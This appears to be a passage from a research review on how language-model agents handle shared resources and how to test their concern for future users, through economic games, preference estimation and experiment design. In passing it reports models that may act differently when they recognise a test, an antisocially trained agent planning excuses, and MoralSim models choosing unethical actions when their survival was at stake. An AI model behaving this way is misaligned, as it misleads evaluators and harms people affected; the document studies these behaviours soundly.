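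A default may hint at what the other players will do or what the experimenter recommends, so a player in the contribution game has good reason to use it. It is harder to see why the difference between "pre-selected" and "pre-filled" should matter. Montero-Porras and colleagues also found that the permissive wording weakened the effect of both helpful and harmful defaults, so its main effect on these models was not to make their choices more selfish.

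The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning or explanation, because the method required the probabilities of the possible answers. A model allowed to reason first might better resist a bad default. Wording can push extraction in either direction, so it better explains why results vary than why agents deplete resources in the first place.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

The remaining possibility is that agents deplete a resource because they put their own earnings first. A low contribution or a large harvest doesn't prove this, because a generous agent may plan badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. Apart from a constant scale, their formula for what an agent wants is

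U = m[(1 − a) × own earnings + a × partner's earnings] − q × gap in earnings + e × environmental outcome.

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The share a measures altruism and corresponds to α = a/(1 − a), so an agent with a = 0.5 values its partner's earnings as much as its own.

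Five other quantities describe how an agent falls short of what it wants. They are how reliably it picks the better option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it chooses at random. If ω is the probability of looking only one round ahead and ε is the probability of a random choice among the 11 available actions, the probability of a given action is

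P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) × P(full plan) + ω × P(one round)] + ε/11.

The two probabilities in the brackets include the other three quantities. Abels and colleagues look for the combinations of preferences and mistakes that make an agent's choices most likely, and give some weight to prior assumptions that favour good planning.

The same choices could fit many combinations of weights on an agent's own money, its partner's earnings and the environment, so the study used 500 scenarios with different stakes for each of three games. In the public goods game, contributing helps the environment in some scenarios and harms it in others. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 to the agent and 0.9 to its partner, and changes the environmental outcome by one unit. A selfish agent never contributes. An agent that values both players' earnings equally and ignores the environment always contributes. An agent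 that values its own money and the environment equally, and ignores its partner's earnings, contributes only when doing so helps the environment. A single version of the game could not distinguish all three agents.

Other features of the design help identify mistakes. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times to see how consistent each model was. They told the agent the exact rule its partner followed, so it didn't have to guess whether the partner would cooperate. Games lasted one to five rounds, and in the final round the agent had no later rounds to plan for.

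Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B were first tested without being told what to value. In 15 separate choice tasks, such as dividing money or paying to cancel emission permits, all three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. But in the three games they played, their estimated altruism was close to zero. Their environmental weight was also close to zero in the one common-pool game.

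The difference persisted in final rounds, and in every game, each model earned more for itself than its answers in the separate tasks predicted. Neither poor planning over several rounds nor uncertainty about the partner can explain that. This is the best evidence in these studies that some models act selfishly when a choice affects both their own earnings and other outcomes.

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. The instructions usually changed choices in the intended direction, but less reliably in the common-pool game. An agent told to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. The average estimated weight was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, and only 0.42 in the common-pool game, where agents had a resource to preserve.

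These estimates may not reflect fixed traits. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from mistakes, and they used only one wording for each game. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in another, which suggests they capture something stable. But all the games had a similar format, with tokens and a partner that followed a disclosed rule. A model might reasonably give less weight to a scripted partner's earnings than to money for a charity.

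The environmental weight also differs from β, because the environmental outcome is only a number shown to the agent. Nobody receives it, and it affects no later group. An agent could value a healthy fish stock for its own sake without caring about whoever fishes there next, or value it only because people will need it.

### Which explanation fits which models

Failure to foresee the consequences best explains why the weaker models of 2023 and 2024 depleted shared resources. Claude 3 Haiku could not work out the sustainable limit but could use it when told what it was, while Llama-2-13B could do neither. Llama-3-70B is an intermediate case because it could work out the consequences but rarely acted on them without a prompt or steering.

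Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the three 2026 models in the energy game, since all of them kept the reserve healthy until demand exceeded renewal. Gemini improved with more reasoning, which suggests that it had planned poorly. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 may have been impatient, or they may have expected the others to drain the reserve or the run to be short. Self-interest is the best-supported explanation for the three models that Abels and colleagues tested, although those results come from games with only two players.

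Each study used its own instructions, game and models, so wording affects all these comparisons. It is also hard to describe a model from one experiment, as the results for GPT-5.4-mini show. In Rehm's fishery, where agents could talk and fish were plentiful, its groups sustained the fish stock in all five runs. In the energy game, where agents could not talk, its groups emptied the reserve in all ten runs of the scarcest version. When Montero-Porras and colleagues pre-selected an extraction of 26 tokens, the model chose that number 90% of the time. Scarcity, lack of communication and wording could each explain part of the difference, but no experiment has yet varied all three with the same model.

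## What a test of concern for future users must contain

When a player takes 10 units from a pool and could have taken 20, an observer may conclude that she cares about the people who will use it next. Her restraint is good evidence of this only if several premises hold:

1. She understands how her choice affects later users.
2. She will not benefit from her restraint herself.
3. She is not holding back for the sake of her contemporaries.
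4. She believes that her restraint can make a difference.
5. She would take more if nobody inherited the pool.
6. She is more willing to hold back when later users gain more from it.

A player who fails one of these conditions may still care about later users, but her choice is no longer evidence that she does.

### Checking the premises

Players who misread the rules can look selfish or considerate by accident, so experimenters often quiz them. Baumgartner, Guizar Rosales and Knoch (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, asked 77 students how much each could take on average without harming the next group, and left out the five who got it wrong. A quiz is not enough for a language model, because Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit in GovSim when asked but ignored it when fishing.

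A better control states the consequence beside each option, which may also make a model's choices less sensitive to wording. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had language models choose between a sure result and a gamble in realistic stories, then measured how far rewording a story moved the point at which the models switched from one to the other. The shift was 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale in three stories where a poor result set off a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and 0.15 to 0.24 in three where a poor result was just a lower number.

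A player who might return has a selfish reason to preserve the pool. Experimenters usually remove this reason by letting each person play only once and keeping the groups apart. They can start each language-model agent without any memory and tell it that it will not play again. The test must also distinguish concern for future users from patience. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how much future money a model values as highly as $1,000 now, but a model that cares only about its own money could still score as very patient.

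Having one player per generation removes both loyalty to contemporaries and doubt about what they will do, so either change could explain a rise in restraint. A version with several players who know one another's choices helps separate these explanations.

Doubts about others also matter outside the laboratory. Hauser describes an experiment by Andre and colleagues (2024) in which Americans divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights climate change. They thought 51% of others were willing to act against climate change, but the true figure was 62%. Donations rose when the researchers corrected this belief and told people how many others thought climate change needed addressing. The people who gave more probably did not care more than before. With language models, an experimenter can use scripted contemporaries and disclose their rule, as Abels and colleagues did.

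Baumgartner and colleagues used a control that checks both understanding and trust. Students in groups of four could each take up to 20 points, with each point worth one Swiss franc. Taking more than 40 points as a group triggered an 80% cut in payoffs. In half of the 16 rounds the cut fell on the group itself, and in the other half on a group that came about a week later. If the other three players take 10 points each, a player who takes 20 when her own group is at risk ends up with 4, so even a selfish player holds back.

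Half of the 72 students in the final sample usually took more than 10 points when only the next group was at risk. They took 6.7 points more in those rounds than when their own group was at risk, while the other half took almost the same amount in both. The two halves did not differ in how much they took when their own group was at risk, so the heavier takers evidently understood the limit and could keep to it. But they may have expected the others in their group to be less careful when only strangers would suffer.

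The control version, which has no successors, needs the same limit, wording and feedback as the version with successors. Even then, a player who holds back in both versions may have both a habit of moderation and a concern for later users, either of which would be enough to restrain her. The comparison would not reveal her concern, so researchers have reason to look for changes in behaviour between versions and to treat the absence of a change as inconclusive.

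Changing how much later users gain has a similar limitation, because someone with a high β may hold back as readily for a small gain as for a large one. The experimenter therefore needs to include gains too small to justify the sacrifice. Players may also respond to the size of the numbers themselves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

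The models' rates of cooperation changed substantially, often rising for some models and falling for others. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". A test of concern should therefore include versions with all payoffs multiplied by the same factor. A model's response to later users' gains is weak evidence of concern unless it is clearly larger than its response to this rescaling.

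### Six versions of one decision

Suppose a language-model agent must take either 10 or 20 units from a pool. It plays once and has no memory of other games. If the pool survives, separate heirs share a fixed payment. The heirs make no choices, so the agent doesn't have to guess what they will do. The experimenter varies whether the agent decides alone or with four others, and whether there are no heirs, heirs who gain 20 units in total, or heirs who gain 200.

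A lone agent saves the pool by taking 10. With five agents, the pool survives only if all of them take 10, and the experimenter tells the agent that the other four have done so. Each unit the agent leaves also pays half a unit to each of the other four. The 2014 game has no such payment, but without it a loyal agent and a selfish one would make the same choices here. Taking 10 instead of 20 costs the agent 10 units, gives its four contemporaries 20 in total, and gives the heirs G. In the five-agent version, it holds back if

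20α + βG ≥ 10.

When it decides alone, the condition is βG ≥ 10. The table shows what four invented agents would take. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Invented agent | Alone, no heirs | Alone, heirs gain 20 | Alone, heirs gain 200 | Five agents, no heirs | Five agents, heirs gain 20 | Five agents, heirs gain 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish planner (α = 0, β = 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
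| Loyal group member (α = 1, β = 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Concerned for later users (α = 0, β = 0.1) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Repeats sustainability talk whatever the payoffs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An experimenter who ran only the version in the last column would see three of the four agents hold back, each for a different reason. In GovSim the selfish planner might hold back too, because it would be saving fish for itself. Only the concerned agent changes its choice when the heirs' gain changes.

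In a second version of the test, the experimenter could keep the others' choices hidden. The concerned agent would then take 10 for a gain of 200 only if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that all four others had held back. Comparing the two versions would show how much depletion comes from distrust. Testing more sizes of gain would give an estimate of β. For example, a lone agent that takes 20 when the heirs gain 50 but 10 when they gain 100 has a β between 0.1 and 0.2.

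Real agents may also have mixed motives. An agent with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.03 would hold back only in the last column, where its two weak motives are just strong enough together.

The agents' explanations should not count towards the result, because an agent that cares about future users and one that only repeats sustainability talk might give identical reasons for taking 10. Rehm reports that agents expressed ethical concern throughout the fishery simulation, even as they sacrificed their peers and themselves. *Social Priors* (2026) describes an agent that planned its excuses before it took its catch, though researchers had trained its underlying model to be antisocial.

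Group results can also mislead about how individual agents behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares nine models with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas on a network. One model reproduced the human pattern, in which cooperation fell and then levelled off, but its individual agents did not behave like individual people. The experimenter should therefore record each agent's choices as well as whether the pool survived.

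Because a model's answer can vary from run to run, each version needs many runs. If an agent holds back 50% of the time without heirs and 60% of the time with them, an experimenter needs about 390 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those runs should cover many wordings. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote many versions of seven standard economic tasks without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple description of a model's behaviour to some versions and used it to predict choices in another. Its predictions were often worse than those of a description fitted directly to that version. The same check would work here. An estimate of β from one set of wordings should predict the agent's choices in other wordings.

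No published study appears to have given language-model agents a shared resource that passes to wholly separate heirs and compared their choices with those in a version without heirs. Two studies come close. In the donor game in Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the richer half of each generation survives into the next, so many agents play with their own successors. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have limited lifespans and can spend energy to create offspring that inherit their personality traits, but parents and offspring can be alive at the same time.

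### Difficulties special to language models

People in most of these games take home money, but a language model that takes 20 units receives only a line of text confirming it. If the model doesn't value the units, taking 10 instead of 20 is no sacrifice and provides little evidence about β.

Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of unpaid tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. In some versions the tokens had no further meaning. In others, the instructions said that the final number would determine how much computing power an AI received, how strongly the experimenters steered it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person got. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious.

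Stated consequences can therefore affect choices even if nobody delivers them. But the models may have been imitating people, who also tend to be more cautious when the stakes are real. *Artificial Effort* (2026) has a useful design for separating these possibilities. It includes versions with and without an offer of pay, each with and without a request to behave like a human, plus a neutral version that mentions neither. An intergenerational game could use the same combinations. It could also give the units a real use. Each agent might have a task to finish in limited computing time, and any time it left unused would go to another agent with its own task. Restraint would then reduce the agent's chance of finishing its work, whether or not it cares about being paid.

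It also matters who the heirs are. When tokens had no further meaning, five of the nine models chose differently depending on whether they were deciding for themselves, another AI or a person. Kimi K3 accepted a sure 7.8 tokens instead of the gamble when deciding for a person, but required 9.6 when deciding for itself. Claude Opus 5 was most cautious for a person and least cautious for another AI, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated all three alike. These choices measure caution rather than generosity, since the models gave up nothing for anyone else, but they suggest that a β estimated with human heirs may not apply to AI heirs.

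An agent may also cooperate with heirs that are copies of itself for reasons other than concern for them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%. They mostly reasoned about their own payoff, arguing that a player who thought as they did would probably cooperate when they did, and seldom mentioned the players' joint welfare. Three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so even a passing remark that the heirs run on the same model could affect the result.

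These were simultaneous games, but similar reasoning could affect a game with successors. Suppose five copies of a model each form a generation and share a pool of 60 units that refills if the current player takes 30 or fewer. Each chooses before learning its position, as people did in the experiment by Bayle and colleagues. If all five choose 30, each gets 30. If all five choose 60, the first gets 60 and the rest get nothing, for an average of 12. A selfish agent that expects its copies to choose as it does would therefore choose 30. To remove this selfish reason for restraint, the experimenter can tell the agent its position and show it a full pool before it chooses. Comparing successors that are copies, other models and people would show whether any remaining restraint depends on how much the successors resemble the agent.

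A model's training data may include accounts of published games, such as that 10 units is the fair share in the 2014 game or that GovSim rewards moderation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round of a public goods game. Human contributions then fall over time, but the models' did not. The models may have learned from published accounts how such a game begins, but a general tendency to cooperate could also produce this pattern. Training text can change how models play. *Social Priors* reports that groups running on prosocially trained models sustained a fishery much longer than groups running on antisocially trained ones.

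Rewording a game removes only part of the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which concerns exam questions, concludes that paraphrasing counters the recall of exact text, but that only new material can reveal knowledge a model has absorbed from many sources. For a resource game, the experimenter could choose a limit that isn't half of the maximum, or reverse the usual lesson that taking less helps future users. Suppose an invasive weed is spreading through a lake, and removing each unit costs an agent money but leaves the next users with more fish. An agent that cares about those users would remove more, while one that associates sustainability with taking less from nature might remove less.

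Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to testing whether an artificial setting affects a model's choices. Their token games look like experiments, with abstract options and round numbers, while their realistic stories involve pensions, crops or an AI's independence from human review. Claude Opus 5 was close to neutral about risk when it played for its own tokens, but strongly cautious in six of the 13 stories. Most of the other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all the stories.

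The change in Opus 5 doesn't show that it recognised the token games as tests, because the stories also gave it new reasons for caution. In the pension story, for example, it wrote about teachers who could not replan their retirement. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the story and payoffs the same and changing only the signs of a test, such as a mention of researchers or scoring. If restraint rose with such signs, part of it would be a response to being tested. A game built around a shared computing budget that agents use during ordinary work would have fewer of these signs.

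### From the game to conduct elsewhere

Even a well-controlled game shows only how someone behaves in that game. Hauser and colleagues looked beyond their game by comparing 128 countries on a 2012 democracy index and a 2013 energy sustainability index. Democracy scores accounted for 36% of the variation in sustainability scores (R² = 0.36). This result is consistent with their finding that voting preserves resources, but is weak evidence for that finding.

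Each extra point on the democracy index went with 0.585 more points on the sustainability index. That figure fell to 0.211 when Hauser and colleagues adjusted for national income, inequality, population, literacy, unemployment, life expectancy and corruption. Secure and affordable energy, which benefits people now, also raises a country's sustainability score. The environmental part of the index supports their argument better, because its link with democracy hardly changed after the same adjustments (0.652 before and 0.662 after), although democracy by itself explained only 21% of the variation. But efficiency and cleaner energy raise even the environmental score, and they can lower bills and air pollution for the voters who choose them.

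Hauser and colleagues call these results preliminary and correlational. Some other difference between countries may explain the link, and citizens of a democracy do not vote on a single limit that binds everyone. Even if democracy caused better energy policy, that would not show that voters in democracies care more about later generations, just as the fuller pools in the 2014 experiment did not show that its voters cared more.

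Brain measures give researchers better evidence of individual motives, but not of behavior outside the laboratory. Baumgartner and colleagues scanned their students during the game. Students held back more for the next group if they showed stronger connections within and between two sets of brain regions, one linked to understanding other people and the other to self-control. This fits the idea that restraint requires people to imagine later users and resist temptation. However, students with relatively more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, a region linked to taking others' perspectives, held back less, the opposite of what Baumgartner and colleagues had predicted.

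The students' own reports suggest a reason. Those who held back said the next group's point of view had influenced them more, while the heavier takers said they had thought more about their contemporaries. One player's restraint in those rounds gave her contemporaries nothing, so the heavier takers may have been trying to guess how much the others would take rather than acting out of loyalty to them.

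Students who rated altruistic values as more important took less from the pool, whereas valuing nature made no significant difference. This supports concern for people as a motive. But the students rated their values after playing, and some may have chosen ratings that matched how they had played. None of these measures tests whether students who protected the next group also saved energy or gave money to help later generations.

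People's stated views are also an uncertain guide to their concern for future users. Hauser cites a United Nations survey of 73,000 people in which 80% wanted stronger government action on climate change. He doubts that support would be as high if people had to act themselves.

One way to bring games for language models closer to ordinary conduct is to make the moral conflict explicit. MoralSim (Backmann et al., 2025) does this with prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which the action with the highest payoff is unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. In GovSim, by contrast, agents can earn more in the long run by looking after the lake. No model tested in MoralSim consistently chose the ethical action, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Choices depended strongly on the type of game and on whether the agent's survival was at stake.

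MoralSim makes it harder to treat success in GovSim as a sign of good character, but its agents still choose between labelled actions in a game, and the game has no later users. Its contracts and privacy rules also complicate the test, because a model may follow a well-known rule against breaking promises but have no such rule about leaving resources for strangers.

Later work gives little reason to assume that choices in games carry over to other settings. Dong and colleagues found that behaviour often failed to carry over between two wordings of the same task. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise warn that answers about gambles may not predict whether a model will break safety rules when it acts as an agent. To test this directly, researchers could estimate β for a range of models in the six-version game, then give the same models long tasks with a shared computing budget and measure how much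 each leaves for the next agent. A correlation between β and the amount left would be the first direct evidence that the game predicts behaviour outside it.
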